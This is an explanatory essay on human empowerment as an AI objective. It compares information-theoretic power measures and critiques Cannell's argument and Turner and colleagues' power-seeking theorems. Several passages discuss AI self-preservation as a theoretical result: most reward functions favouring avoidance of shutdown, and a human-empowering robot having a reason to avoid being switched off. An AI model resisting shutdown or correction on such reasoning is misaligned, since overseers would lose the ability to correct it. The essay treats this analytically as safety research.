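# Human empowerment as an objective for AI systems, and what it means for human control

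## What it means to give an AI the goal of human empowerment

An artificial intelligence (AI) system with the goal of human empowerment tries to increase what people are able to bring about, whatever they turn out to want. Most proposals for making AI beneficial instead have the system follow people's instructions, or work out what people value and pursue that. Research on empowerment is a smaller field that began with simulated creatures on a grid and now includes proposals for highly capable AI. In this research, "empowerment" means a person's capacity to influence what happens next. Researchers usually measure it by channel capacity, a quantity from information theory. Channel capacity is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a choice of actions can reliably carry into later states of the world. Someone who can reliably bring about whichever of two outcomes they choose has one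 bit of empowerment, and someone who can do so with eight outcomes has three.

### A saver and her assistant

Suppose a woman has $50,000 in a savings account and a software assistant with access to her accounts and paperwork. The assistant has no information about what she is saving for. She might open a bakery, put a niece through university, or buy a boat. The assistant can still expand or protect her options, for instance by moving the money to an account that pays more interest, stopping a fraudulent transfer, or renewing her passport before it lapses.

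Her assistant's designers could have told it simply to do what she says. That leaves her in charge, but it gives the assistant little guidance when she says nothing, and much depends on how it interprets her words. If she once said "keep my money safe", the assistant has to work out whether she ruled out a share fund. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, note that people still argue in court over what exactly counts as "harm", and they doubt that a robot can apply such a word when it perceives the world so differently from a human.

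Designers could instead tell an AI to satisfy a person's preferences, which it must then infer. The best-known formal version is the assistance game, a model in which an AI is uncertain about a person's goal and learns it while helping. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this approach requires people to have true preferences that can be discovered, whereas people's goals change and their behaviour may not reveal them. For example, if a saver looks at boats every winter but never buys one, the assistant would struggle to tell whether she wants one, and if it guesses wrong, it may put down a deposit on a boat she doesn't want.

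The remaining objective is to increase her power. An assistant with this goal doesn't need a theory of what the money is for, but it also needs other information. Salge and Polani write that the machine has to recognise the human, know which actions are open to her, know how she perceives the world, and predict the consequences of what she does. Heitzig and Potham also assume a model of how people would behave under different goals, without any belief about which goal they actually have. This approach assumes that a machine can judge what is possible for someone more reliably than what she wants. That seems plausible for bank accounts and passports, but it is less obvious for abilities that depend on other people, such as persuading a business partner.

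A related family of proposals, known as impact measures, penalises an AI for changing the world too much relative to some baseline. Some of these measures also count the options that an action closes off. But Heitzig and Potham note that they count options from the AI's point of view, so an assistant could score well while the saver's options shrank.

### The vocabulary

Several terms from AI research make the example more precise. A *state* is a full description of the situation at a given moment, including her balance, her health, and the date on her passport. An *action* is something she or the assistant can do in that state, and a *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each state, possibly with some randomness.

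The *horizon* is how far ahead the system looks when it evaluates her power. Suppose the assistant could lock her money into a two-year deposit at a better rate. With a one-month horizon, the deposit counts as a loss because she cannot touch the money, but with a five-year horizon it counts as a gain. The *discount factor* reduces the weight of the future more gradually. It is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of an option once for each step into the future. At 0.9 a year, an option ten years away counts for about a third as much as one available today, while at 0.99 it counts for about nine-tenths as much.

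*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals benefit from the same intermediate ones, such as resources and survival. Money and good health would help the saver with the bakery, the niece or the boat, so an assistant might serve her without knowing which she will choose. The thesis is better known as a reason for alarm, because an AI with almost any goal would also benefit from acquiring resources and staying switched on.

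*Corrigibility* is the disposition of an AI to let people correct, pause, retrain or shut it down without resisting or manipulating them. *Value loading* is the task of getting an AI to have the objective its designers intend, which includes specifying that objective in the first place. Empowerment is attractive as an objective because it could be shorter to specify, since nobody would have to write down what a good life for a person contains.

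### From simulated creatures to people

The measure was first meant for an agent to use on its own behalf. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, were dissatisfied with utility functions, the scoring rules that determine which situations an artificial agent prefers, because designers had to build and adjust a new one for every task. They looked for a more general measure in what different creatures strive for. A bacterium seeks sugar, a chimpanzee seeks status, and a person seeks money, and they argued that each of these brings more options. They saw a parallel in the board game Othello, where players improved once they grasped the value of "mobility", the number of moves open to them.

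They hypothesized that a single measure of control might help individual creatures survive, since a species adapts slowly through deaths and an individual that dies can't learn from its own. They summed up their advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open", and were explicit that the measure concerns what an agent could do, regardless of what it then does. In small experiments, they evolved sensors and sets of movements for a simulated agent on a grid, scoring each design by how much the agent could influence its own sensor reading four steps later. The experiments included no second agent, so they bear on whether the measure can adapt a creature to its surroundings, but not on whether it is a good way to treat someone else.

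Later work mostly studied single agents. Researchers showed that an agent pursuing only empowerment could balance a simulated pendulum or steady a bicycle without being told to keep it upright, because an upright bicycle can go more places than a fallen one. Salge and Polani's proposal then shifted the focus towards people.

### Salge and Polani's replacement for Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics forbid a robot to harm a human or let one come to harm, and require it to obey humans and protect itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani thought that most people agree with the sentiment but that no robot at the time could apply the laws as worded. They also worried about the usual safety device, a switch that stops everything, because a robot that freezes while doing something vital can hurt someone. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to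 Change the World* (2017) presented their work as a bottom-up alternative to top-down attempts to define how artificial agents should behave.

Three measurements stand in for Asimov's laws, each tracking how much one party's actions influence its own or the other party's sensors. Robot empowerment runs from the robot's actions to its own sensors. A broken robot has none, so a robot that maximises it avoids breakdown without a separate penalty, which roughly covers the third law. Human empowerment runs from the human's actions to the human's sensors, but the robot maximises it, and this stands in for the first law. Transfer empowerment runs from the human's actions to the robot's sensors. It rewards the robot for staying where the human can affect it and for responding predictably when she does, which covers part of what Asimov meant by obedience.

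In one simulation of human empowerment, a laser beam bars a person's way across a room, but a robot can block the beam with its body without being harmed. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, though the effect becomes pronounced only when the person is close enough to walk through the gap. Their empowerment is low when the robot stands right beside them, because it is in the way. The robot would step into the beam because that gives the person more places to go, even though the simulation contains no rule about lasers or being helpful.

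Transfer empowerment is meant to keep the robot near the human, since a robot that maximises only the other two quantities has no particular reason to stay and tends to drift away. Salge and Polani simulated a robot that shuts down whenever it comes too close to a human. Transfer empowerment rises in a ring at the shutdown distance, where the human can stop the robot by stepping towards it. The robot's own empowerment starts to fall in the same ring. They conclude from this overlap that control over any one thing in a shared world is limited, so if one party has all of it, the other has none. This may be the paper's most important observation for human control, because it means that a robot seeking its own power and a robot seeking the human's can act in opposite ways in the same situation.

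Salge and Polani argue against ranking the three kinds of empowerment strictly, as Asimov ranked his laws, because a robot can nearly always increase human empowerment by some tiny amount and so would never get to the other two. They considered a weighted sum instead, and illustrated it with a video game from earlier work by Guckelsberger and Salge. When enemies threaten both the player and a computer-controlled companion, the companion saves itself first, lets the player take a minor wound, and then removes the enemies. Asimov's ordering forbids this, but Salge and Polani argue that a player may well prefer losing one life point to losing the companion.

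That defence led them to conjecture that, with a long enough horizon, a robot that maximised only human empowerment would also protect itself and respond to people, since a wrecked or unresponsive robot can't help anyone later. They did not test this. If the conjecture holds, the robot would also have a reason, for the human's sake, to avoid being switched off, which is a concern in a safety proposal.

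They claimed less for the scheme than its title suggests. The simulations are proofs of principle in simple worlds with simulated humans, and they say explicitly that they are not offering a complete account of ethical behaviour. They call the time horizon a critical limitation. A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet or a fall into a pit, but would miss cases where a restriction now brings benefits later, as when environmental law limits what people may do today. Lengthening the horizon requires dramatically more computation. The designer also still chooses which of the human's senses to include in the model, and this determines what the robot protects, so an assistant that tracked only the saver's bank balance would protect only that.

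### From proposals to trained systems and axioms

Machine-learning researchers began to build such helpers in 2020. According to Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Du and colleagues (2020) replaced channel capacity, which is hard to compute, with an easier-to-compute proxy, the spread of end states when actions are random. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained agents to help others by giving them more choices, and Myers and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to approximate channel capacity.

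The boldest claim for the idea came from outside this experimental work, in Jacob Cannell's post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) on the forum LessWrong. Cannell argued from instrumental convergence that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us". In the discussion under the post, he limited the claim to the long-term part of what people want, and suggested that an AI could learn the short-term part from people directly.

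Heitzig and Potham object to defining empowerment as channel capacity because it has no clear interpretation in terms of reaching goals, which is a large part of what people mean by power. They instead measure how well a person could attain each of a wide range of possible goals, given that people make mistakes and cannot evaluate every option. They also extend the measure from one person to many. Both versions of their work rely partly on axioms, conditions that a reasonable measure ought to satisfy, such as a requirement that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should count as an improvement. They are motivated by two concerns that the earlier literature had mostly kept separate, that AI systems might gradually strip people of power and that power to pursue varied goals is itself part of living well. They hope that corrigibility will follow from the objective without being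 added separately. In 2025 they offered only a "cautious assessment" that the approach might be safer than having an AI maximise people's utility directly, and in the 2026 paper they leave the empirical test to a companion study.

### Having power and using it

Salge and Polani describe an agent near a cliff. Other things equal, it prefers a spot from which it could jump, because jumping is one more option. If the fall would break the agent, it never jumps, but it "will just want to possess the option". If the ground is slippery, it backs away from the edge a little. This is sound behaviour for a robot choosing its own movements.

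Suppose a saver decides to spend her $50,000 on a boat. Until she buys it, she could put the money towards a bakery or a degree instead. An assistant that follows orders would pay the seller, and so would one that serves her inferred preferences, if it has inferred them correctly. An assistant that maximises her power may count the purchase as a loss. The purchase is a *conversion*, meaning that she uses power for an end she has chosen and is left with less of it. One commenter on Cannell's post objected that an AI of this kind would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them, and Cannell conceded that taking the long view does favour saving over spending.

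Yet Klyubin and his colleagues counted money as power because of the opportunities it brings, and an opportunity is worth little if nobody is allowed to take it. Power is valuable because people can use it, but using it often reduces it. Can a system whose only purpose is to increase the saver's power let her use it?

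## How a person's power is measured

The formula an assistant uses to measure the saver's power partly determines whether it would let her buy her boat. Researchers have proposed several formulas, which give different scores even when a person faces only two doors.

### Channel capacity

The oldest formula starts from uncertainty. Suppose a woman is standing in a hallway with four doors, and an observer can only guess which room she will end up in. Learning which action she took removes some or all of that uncertainty, and the amount removed is the *mutual information* between her action and the later state of the world.

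Information theory measures uncertainty by *entropy*, written H. To calculate it, multiply the probability p of each outcome by −log₂ p and add up the results. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess. With A for the person's action and S for the later state,

mutual information = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the action.

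Mutual information depends on her habits. If she always takes the first door, the observer learns nothing new from hearing about her action, so the mutual information is zero even though three other doors are open. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions would give, so her habits don't affect it. The channel here is the world, which carries her choices as a telephone line carries a message.

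If each of the four doors reliably leads to a different room, the maximum comes from choosing each door equally often. H(S) is then log₂ 4 = 2, and knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the result, so her empowerment is 2 bits. An extra action increases empowerment only if it leads to a different result. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a robot can open four doors for a person, but one is too small for her and two others lead to the same place. Opening all four gives her no more empowerment than opening two that she can use and that lead to different places.

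Unreliable actions lower the score. Suppose a person has two actions, each meant to take her to a different room, and each misfires 10% of the time, sending her to the other room. If she chooses them equally often, H(S) is 1 bit and H(S | A) is 0.47 bits, so her empowerment is about 0.53 bits. A 10% failure rate lowers the score this much because channel capacity measures how much she could communicate through her actions without error, and she would have to use almost half of them to guard against misfires she can't predict. If the actions misfired half the time, the capacity would be zero. The formula doesn't account for which room she intended to reach, so if the actions misfired every time, the capacity would return to 1 bit, because the result would again depend entirely on what she did.

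For longer periods, Du and colleagues replace the single action with a sequence of actions and consider only the final state. Their formula fixes the whole sequence in advance, so it ignores the person's ability to react to what she sees along the way. Suppose one of the doors opens only with a random code, which appears on a screen when she reaches it. She could read the code and get through, but the formula treats the door as practically locked because she would almost never guess the right digits beforehand. Other researchers have extended the calculation to agents that react as they go.

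### Why the target should be states

Klyubin and his colleagues measured the effect of an agent's actions on its own sensors, and Salge and Polani did the same for people. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes how this measure can go wrong. In a text world, a command that echoes whatever the agent types would bring its score close to the maximum. A mirror has a similar effect in a three-dimensional world because every arm movement produces a visible change, so an assistant that maximised a person's score might surround her with mirrors.

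The usual remedy is to measure how her actions affect the state of the world. A full description of the state already includes the position of her arms, so a mirror adds no new information. This helps a great deal, but someone still has to decide which differences between states to count. A woman with a notebook can write any 100 digits she likes, and a full description of the world includes what she wrote. That gives her more than 330 bits of empowerment, while a free choice among eight careers gives her three.

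### Cheaper substitutes

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical. With four possible moves at each step, a person has about a trillion possible sequences of 20 moves. The standard procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, works for small worlds whose probabilities fit in a table, but it doesn't scale to large worlds or long horizons. Researchers who wanted to train assistants therefore needed a faster method.

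The simplest substitute for channel capacity is the logarithm of the number of different states the person could reach. The two are equal when each action has only one possible result. Du and colleagues calculated this logarithm in a small grid world by sampling 1,000 sequences of moves and counting the distinct final arrangements of the person and some movable blocks. The method can overstate the person's power when chance plays a large part. If a lottery sends her to one of two rooms whatever she does, the logarithm is 1 bit, but her channel capacity is zero.

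Counting distinct final states also stops making sense in a continuous world, where almost every sample ends somewhere slightly different. Du and colleagues instead simulate random actions and use the variance of the final states, a measure of how widely they spread, as a substitute for empowerment. They assume that random disturbances are about equally strong everywhere and small compared with the effects of actions. On a simulated pendulum, the substitute matched true empowerment in its main features, including having its highest value in the upright position. They left a rigorous study of its properties to future work.

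Even without any disturbance, the variance of a person's final position can fall when she gains options. Suppose random behaviour takes her through one of two doors, at 0 and 10 metres along a corridor. The variance of her final position is 25. If the assistant opens two more doors, at 4 and 6 metres, her channel capacity doubles from 1 bit to 2. But the variance falls to 13 because the new doors are near the middle, so an assistant that maximised variance would keep them shut.

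*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) defines a person's *effective empowerment* as the mutual information between what she actually does now and the state of the world a random number of steps later, added up over time with a discount factor. Unlike measures that take a maximum over the ways she could act, it uses only her actual behavior. Nearer states are more likely to be chosen, and with a discount factor of 0.9, the state is ten steps ahead on average. Myers and colleagues picture each of her actions as a point that represents the probabilities of different futures. If the points are far apart, her choice of action makes a large difference, and an assistant can spread them further by moving an obstacle out of her way.

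They chose this version because a system can observe how people behave but not how a more capable version of them would. They also think it is better suited to helping because it focuses on the states people try to reach. The drawback is that habits affect the score again. In the hallway with four reliable doors, a woman who uses all of them equally often has 2 bits of effective empowerment over a single step. If she takes the first door 90% of the time and the second 10%, she has 0.47 bits, and if she always takes the first, she has none. A fire exit she has never used adds nothing to her score, even though the assistant is meant to protect her options.

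### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham build their measure from goals. A goal, in their sense, is any set of states that a person might want the world to be in, for example all the states in which she owns a bakery. For each goal they calculate her goal-attainment capability C, the discounted probability that she would reach the goal if she pursued it. The calculation goes one step at a time:

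- If the world is already in one of the goal states, C = 1.
- If the process has ended in any other state, C = 0.
- Otherwise, C = γ × the average value of C at the next step, where γ is her discount factor.

Suppose the saver would have an 80% chance of opening a bakery in exactly three years if she tried. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, C is 0.8 × 0.95³, or about 0.69. The average depends on what the assistant and other people do, and on what the saver herself would do if she had that goal, including her mistakes. Because her behaviour can respond to each new state, the formula also counts what she can achieve by reading the code on the screen.

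Heitzig and Potham derive this rule partly from six axioms. For instance, C must depend only on the probabilities of what happens, be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, and be below 1 for a goal she has not yet attained. The axioms narrow down the form of C but leave two functions unspecified, so Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest version, which they call a pragmatic choice.

The second step combines all the capabilities into a single number, her individual power I:

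I = log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all possible goals)

The exponent ζ (zeta), which is greater than 1, determines how much extra weight the measure gives to goals she can attain reliably. This time the axioms do force the form of the equation. They require that no goal gets special weight, and that a higher capability for any goal means more power. When the saver compares two situations, goals that are equally attainable in both must not affect which is better, and adding an unreachable goal must change nothing. Together, these axioms imply that I must be calculated from a sum in which the same function is applied to every goal's C.

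Three further axioms determine the function. Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power, which makes the function curve upwards. If one situation gives her more power than another, it must still do so when every goal in both is delayed equally, and only C raised to a constant exponent meets that condition. The last axiom requires power to add up across parts of life that don't affect each other. If she can choose among four jobs (2 bits) and, independently, between two hobbies (1 bit), she has eight combinations, and her power should be 3 bits. The function must therefore include a logarithm, because only a logarithm turns the multiplication into a sum.

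The preference for reliability is the least obvious of these requirements. Heitzig and Potham justify it by noting that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. But the requirement also implies that a person with a 90% chance of attaining one goal and a 10% chance of attaining another has more power than a person with a 50% chance of each. Someone who wanted a substantial chance at each goal could reasonably disagree.

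Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, based on a symmetry argument. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A person who can bring about any of them for certain has 2 bits of power. If the same outcome happens whatever she does, she has 0 bits. If chance picks one of the four with equal probability, each goal has a capability of ¼, and her power is (1 − ζ) × 2 bits. In that last case "nature" has all the power and she has none, so they think her score should be −2 bits, as far below zero as full control is above it, which requires ζ = 2.

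For the two actions that misfire 10% of the time, each goal has a capability of 0.9 if delay is ignored. With ζ = 2, her power is log₂ (0.81 + 0.81), or about 0.70 bits. The table compares this with the earlier measures, again ignoring delay and counting only the final rooms as goals.

| Situation | Channel capacity (bits) | Log₂ of reachable states | Individual power I, with ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
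| Four reliable doors | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two actions, each of which misfires 10% of the time | 0.53 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Two reliable doors, but the person picks the wrong one 10% of the time | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| One of two rooms at random, whatever she does | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| The same room, whatever she does | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Channel capacity drops by almost half when the doors misfire, but stays at 1 bit when the mistake is hers. Individual power falls equally in both cases, which seems right, since she ends up in the wrong room equally often. The values of I in the last two rows are harder to defend. She has no say in either case, yet an assistant that maximised I would gain a full bit by replacing the lottery with a fixed result. By the same reasoning, people whose government assigned them jobs by decree would have more power than people whose government assigned them by lottery. Predictability helps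 people plan, but it is a stretch to call it power.

Heitzig and Potham also prove that, for a single decision by someone who never makes mistakes, individual power is never lower than channel capacity when ζ = 1. For the two misfiring actions, individual power is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits, and channel capacity is 0.53 bits. For a larger ζ, individual power is never lower than a penalised channel capacity, which subtracts (ζ − 1) times the remaining uncertainty H(S | A) before taking the maximum. This guarantee can be weak, since with ζ = 2 the penalised figure is only 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06 bits, while individual power is 0.70 bits. The guarantee no longer holds when people make mistakes, because mistakes reduce individual power and leave channel capacity unchanged. Heitzig and Potham only conjecture that something similar holds for a series of decisions.

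### How many options to offer

A person is more likely to choose wrongly when she has more options. Heitzig and Potham use this to derive how many options an assistant should offer her. They assume *Boltzmann rationality*, a common model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes choose a worse one. The number β (beta) represents how accurately she chooses. If exactly one option on a menu fits her goal, she is e^β times as likely to choose it as any particular wrong one, or about 20 times as likely when β = 3.

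On a menu of k options, each serving a different goal, her probability of choosing the right one is e^β / (e^β + k − 1). All k goals have this same capability, so

I = log₂ k + ζ log₂ [e^β / (e^β + k − 1)]

The first term rises as the menu grows, and the second falls because she makes more mistakes. At the best size the two effects balance, which happens when e^β + k − 1 = ζk. Solving for k gives

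k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

For β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options and gives her 2.40 bits. Five options would give her 1.80 bits, and a hundred only 1.51. An assistant that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to stop adding options at 19 or at a hundred, because the capacity of a menu with k options is log₂ k, which keeps rising with k.

This is an advantage over channel capacity, though the result is sensitive to β. The formula gives about two options at β = 1 and about 147 at β = 5. It also leads to surprisingly many mistakes. With 19 options and β = 3, she chooses the right one only 53% of the time. For ζ = 2, her accuracy at the recommended size stays close to one half for any reasonably large β, because a more accurate person gets a longer menu. With ζ = 3 and β = 3, the assistant would offer about ten options, and she would choose correctly 70% of the time.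 Most people would probably feel overwhelmed well before they were choosing wrongly half the time, which is a reason to doubt that ζ = 2 is the right value for this purpose.

Heitzig and Potham also sketch a richer model of behaviour, in which a person sometimes acts from habit and sometimes deliberates, and may have false beliefs about what other people will do. Her accuracy can also vary with the situation, so the assistant would have an incentive to create situations where she decides well. For example, it might present the boat and the bakery in the morning, when she has slept.

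### The encrypting box and the string nobody can find

A commenter under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* imagined an AI that forces a person to sit in front of a box. The box encrypts everything she does and uses the output to decide the fate of the universe. Encryption turns different inputs into different outputs, so none of the information in her actions is lost, and her channel capacity is enormous. But she doesn't know which action leads to which outcome. The commenter concluded that most ways of connecting a person's actions to distinct futures don't let her choose the future according to her values.

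A small version of the box shows that the other measures can miss whether a person knows what her actions will do. If we remove the labels from the hallway with four reliable doors and shuffle the rooms, she no longer knows which door leads to which room. Her channel capacity is still 2 bits, and so is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. The variance of her final position doesn't change either, if the rooms occupy the same four places. Effective empowerment also misses the problem as long as she tries different doors, because it measures only whether different actions lead to different rooms.

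Shuffling the hallway lowers her individual power if the assistant's model of her behaviour accounts for her not knowing which door to choose. Since she can only pick a door at random, her capability for each of the four goals is ¼, and with ζ = 2 her power is log₂ (4 × 1/16), or −2 bits. If the model assumed that she always took the best action for her goal, each capability would be 1, and her power would be 2 bits, the same as before the shuffle.

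The commenter added that a person might prefer to have less power, for example because she wants other people to have some, or because she doesn't want to be able to destroy the sun with a typo. Heitzig and Potham's measure can reflect the risk of a typo, since an extra dangerous option may make her less likely to choose the options she meant to. None of the measures accounts for her wish to have less power herself.

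Cannell raised the second objection against his own proposal. Some of the strings that a person could type today would give her control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but she has no feasible way to find them. Channel capacity doesn't account for this difficulty, so by that measure the wealth is, in Cannell's words, "essentially already yours", as accessible as money in the bank. An assistant that relied on this measure could conclude that the saver with $50,000 was already rich.

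A complete count of reachable states makes the same error. In practice, a count based on random samples avoids it, and so does the variance of random behaviour, because random typing will almost never produce one of the strings. Cannell expected that practical approximations might reduce the problem in this way. But random typing will almost never produce a loan application either, so these two measures also miss much of what she can really do. Effective empowerment avoids the error for a better reason, which is that it is based on what she actually types. Individual power also avoids it, again provided that the model of her behaviour reflects what she can work out. Her capability for the goal of owning those billions is then practically zero.

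Of these measures, only Heitzig and Potham's can escape both objections, and it relies on a model of how a person would behave if she had a given goal to escape each one. An assistance game needs much the same model to infer people's goals, so avoiding that inference doesn't remove the need for the model. If the model overestimates what the saver knows, the assistant will overestimate the power she can use and may therefore not explain her options to her. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models and lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour.

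## The argument that power serves almost any goal

Even a perfect measure of the saver's power would be a useful target only if having more power helped her get what she wants. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* makes the most ambitious case that it would. Cannell's argument can be laid out as four steps:

1. For almost any long-term goal, the best plan begins by gaining power, for example through knowledge, money, health and allies.
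2. A system that increases a person's power therefore carries out the early part of the best plan for her long-term goals.
3. It can do this without knowing what those goals are.
4. So a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of her values.

Cannell supports the opening premise partly with an example from evolution. People reproduce about 30 years after birth, or roughly 100 billion "clock cycles" of the brain by his estimate. No brain could plan each action by its effect on the number of descendants that far ahead. He thinks evolution instead gave people drives that roughly track power, such as curiosity and the desire for status. But he adds that organisms that sought only power would never mate, so even in his example, gaining power isn't enough to reach the goal.

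He also argues that an AI seeking power for itself would have to solve the same technical problems as one seeking power for people. Anyone who thinks those problems can't be solved should therefore stop worrying about power-seeking AI. This is a fair reply to doubts about whether power can be measured, but it leaves open whether maximising a person's power is good for her.

### The limit claim

In the discussion under the post, Cannell stated the idea mathematically. Let V(w_t) be how good the world is at time t by a person's true values, P(w_t) her power at that time, and β the discount factor. One planner chooses the path that maximizes the sum of β^t V(w_t) over all future times, and another maximizes the sum of β^t P(w_t). Cannell claims that, for a wide class of values, the two planners choose nearly the same path as β approaches 1.

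The idea has some intuitive appeal because a patient planner can use the first ten years to gain power while giving up little. With a discount factor of β = 0.9 a year, those years carry about 65% of the total weight, but with β = 0.99 they carry only about 10%.

Cannell also connects the claim to uncertainty. People's values change, and errors in predicting them compound over time. He argues that a planner who handled this properly would end up with a *maximum-entropy* (most uncertain) distribution over her future values, and that planning for that distribution is equivalent to maximising her power.

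### What the theorems prove

Cannell credits the limit claim to "convergence to empowerment theorems". The best-known results of this kind are in Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study an agent that plans perfectly in a world with a finite number of states. Its goal is a *reward function*, which gives each state a score, and it tries to get the highest total score over time. They define the power of a state s by averaging over many possible reward functions:

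POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, and V*(s) is the highest total discounted score the agent could get starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the score of s itself, because the agent is already in s and has no control over that score. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

A small decision tree illustrates their main result. Suppose a dealer offers the saver a boat at a price that expires tonight. If she declines, she can decide each year what to do with the money.

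```
Tonight
├── buy the boat
└── keep the money
    └── Next year
        ├── open a bakery
        ├── pay for her niece's degree
        ├── extend the house
        └── keep the money (and choose again the year after)
```

This could end in five ways, including the one where she simply has savings. If she is equally likely to want each of them most, and delay doesn't matter, then declining the boat is right for four of the five goals.

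Turner and colleagues use a more general argument. If a set of scores makes the boat the best choice, swapping the boat's score with the bakery's makes declining the best choice. Every set of scores that favours the boat therefore has a partner that favours declining. So among all the possible rearrangements of the scores, at least as many favour declining as favour the boat. This is what they mean when they write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

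"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also proves a broader version of its result for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. Such agents tend to go where they have more states to settle in. An agent that is switched off can only stay off, while one that keeps running could settle in many states, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. For the same reason, most reward functions favour staying alive in the video game Pac-Man, even though few of them resemble the game's scoring.

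Turner and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results. The agent must plan perfectly and observe the whole state of the world. The options also have to fall into suitable groups, for example at a fork where taking one branch closes off the other. Without a fork, gaining power can be a detour. In one of their examples, one route gives access to three final states and the other to two of the same three. The first route has more power (3/4 compared with 2/3) but is best for only a third of goals. Similarly, a business degree might let the saver open a bakery, a café or a hotel, but if she wants a bakery or a café, a baking apprenticeship might get her there sooner.

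An early post in this line of research, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, withdrew a stronger statement because the link it had shown was "a bit tautological". The post still said there was a good chance of a fully general theorem that agents tend to seek more control from any starting state. The detour example rules out such a theorem unless it has extra conditions.

### Three claims that are easily confused

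Cannell's argument can seem to follow from these theorems because three claims about power sound alike:

- For most goals, keeping options open is a good first step.
- For most goals, the most empowering choice is the best one at every step.
- Maximising power forever achieves those goals.

In the saver's tree, only the claim about the first step is true. After she declines the boat, she has four options, which give her 2 bits of power. If she opens the bakery, pays for the degree or extends the house, the tree ends and she has 0 bits. The most empowering choice next year, and every year after that, is therefore to keep the money. But keeping the money is best for only one of the five goals, having savings. If she wants a bakery, an assistant that always maximises her power will never help her open one.

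The mismatch grows as she becomes more powerful. If she can use her money in k ways, including saving it, she has log₂ k bits of power, and saving it forever is best for only one in k of the corresponding goals. That is one goal in eight with 3 bits of power, and about one in a thousand with 10 bits.

One of the theorems supports the same conclusion. Turner and colleagues prove that agents concerned with their long-run average reward tend not to stay in any particular state for good, and use this to show that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. But keeping money in a savings account is also a state that a saver could stay in for good, so by the same reasoning most goals require her to withdraw it eventually. Economists have found a similar pattern in their *turnpike theorems*, named after the way the best route for a long trip joins a fast road early and leaves it near the destination.

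Raising the discount factor doesn't solve the problem. As β approaches 1, she loses less and less by opening the bakery a year later, but she still loses the whole goal if she never opens it. The limit claim is therefore false in this tree if it covers the whole path, though it is true of the first step for most goals. Part of Cannell's post fits this weaker reading, where he writes that the plans of selfish and altruistic AIs will look very similar at first and diverge later.

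### Planning for unknown values

The connection with uncertainty suggests a better version of the argument. Suppose the score of each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1, which is the maximum-entropy case that Turner and colleagues use. Any single outcome, such as the boat, is then worth 0.5 on average, while the best of four is worth 0.8. A planner who doesn't know what the saver wants should therefore keep the money available.

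The figure of 0.8 assumes that she finds out which outcome she likes best and then chooses it. If the money stays in the account forever, it is worth only 0.5 on average, no more than the boat. While she is still deciding, a planner who cared about her unknown values would agree with one who maximised her power. Once she has made up her mind, the first would help her spend the money, but the second would not.

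They also differ in how much they increase when options are added. Going from one option to two adds 1 bit of channel capacity and raises the average value of the best outcome from 0.5 to 0.67. Going from eight to sixteen also adds 1 bit, but raises the average only from 0.89 to 0.94. An assistant that maximised channel capacity would give up as much for the second improvement as for the first, even though the second helps her much less.

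Turner and colleagues found further differences between their measure and channel capacity. Suppose the saver can work in Lisbon or Oslo for a year and then retire to the coast or the mountains. She has two possible lives if her first choice determines her second, and four if the choices are independent. In both cases, channel capacity is 1 bit at each stage because it depends only on where she could be at that time. In another of their examples, channel capacity alternates between values depending on whether the horizon is an even or odd number of steps, so it never approaches a limit, which makes it awkward to use in a claim about what happens as planners look further ahead.

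POWER assumes a perfect planner, so like channel capacity, it counts outcomes that nobody could work out how to reach in practice, such as the cryptocurrency wealth. Turner and colleagues also sketch a version that uses the best plan the agent knows, which would be a better measure for people.

### What counts as most goals

The voting argument gives every rearrangement of the scores equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements are more likely than others, since designers usually try to give an AI a good reward function. David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts that these theorems show AI to be an existential threat, develops this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He notes that he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the two scores would make him prefer robbery, but it doesn't follow that he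 could easily have had those values.

The same objection applies to the saver. Suppose 60% of people in her position want a boat more than anything else. Buying it tonight would then have a 60% chance of giving her what she most wants, while declining would have at most a 40% chance. Yet counting each goal equally would still favor declining. A little information about her values can therefore change even the first step, which weakens the claim that an assistant doesn't need such information.

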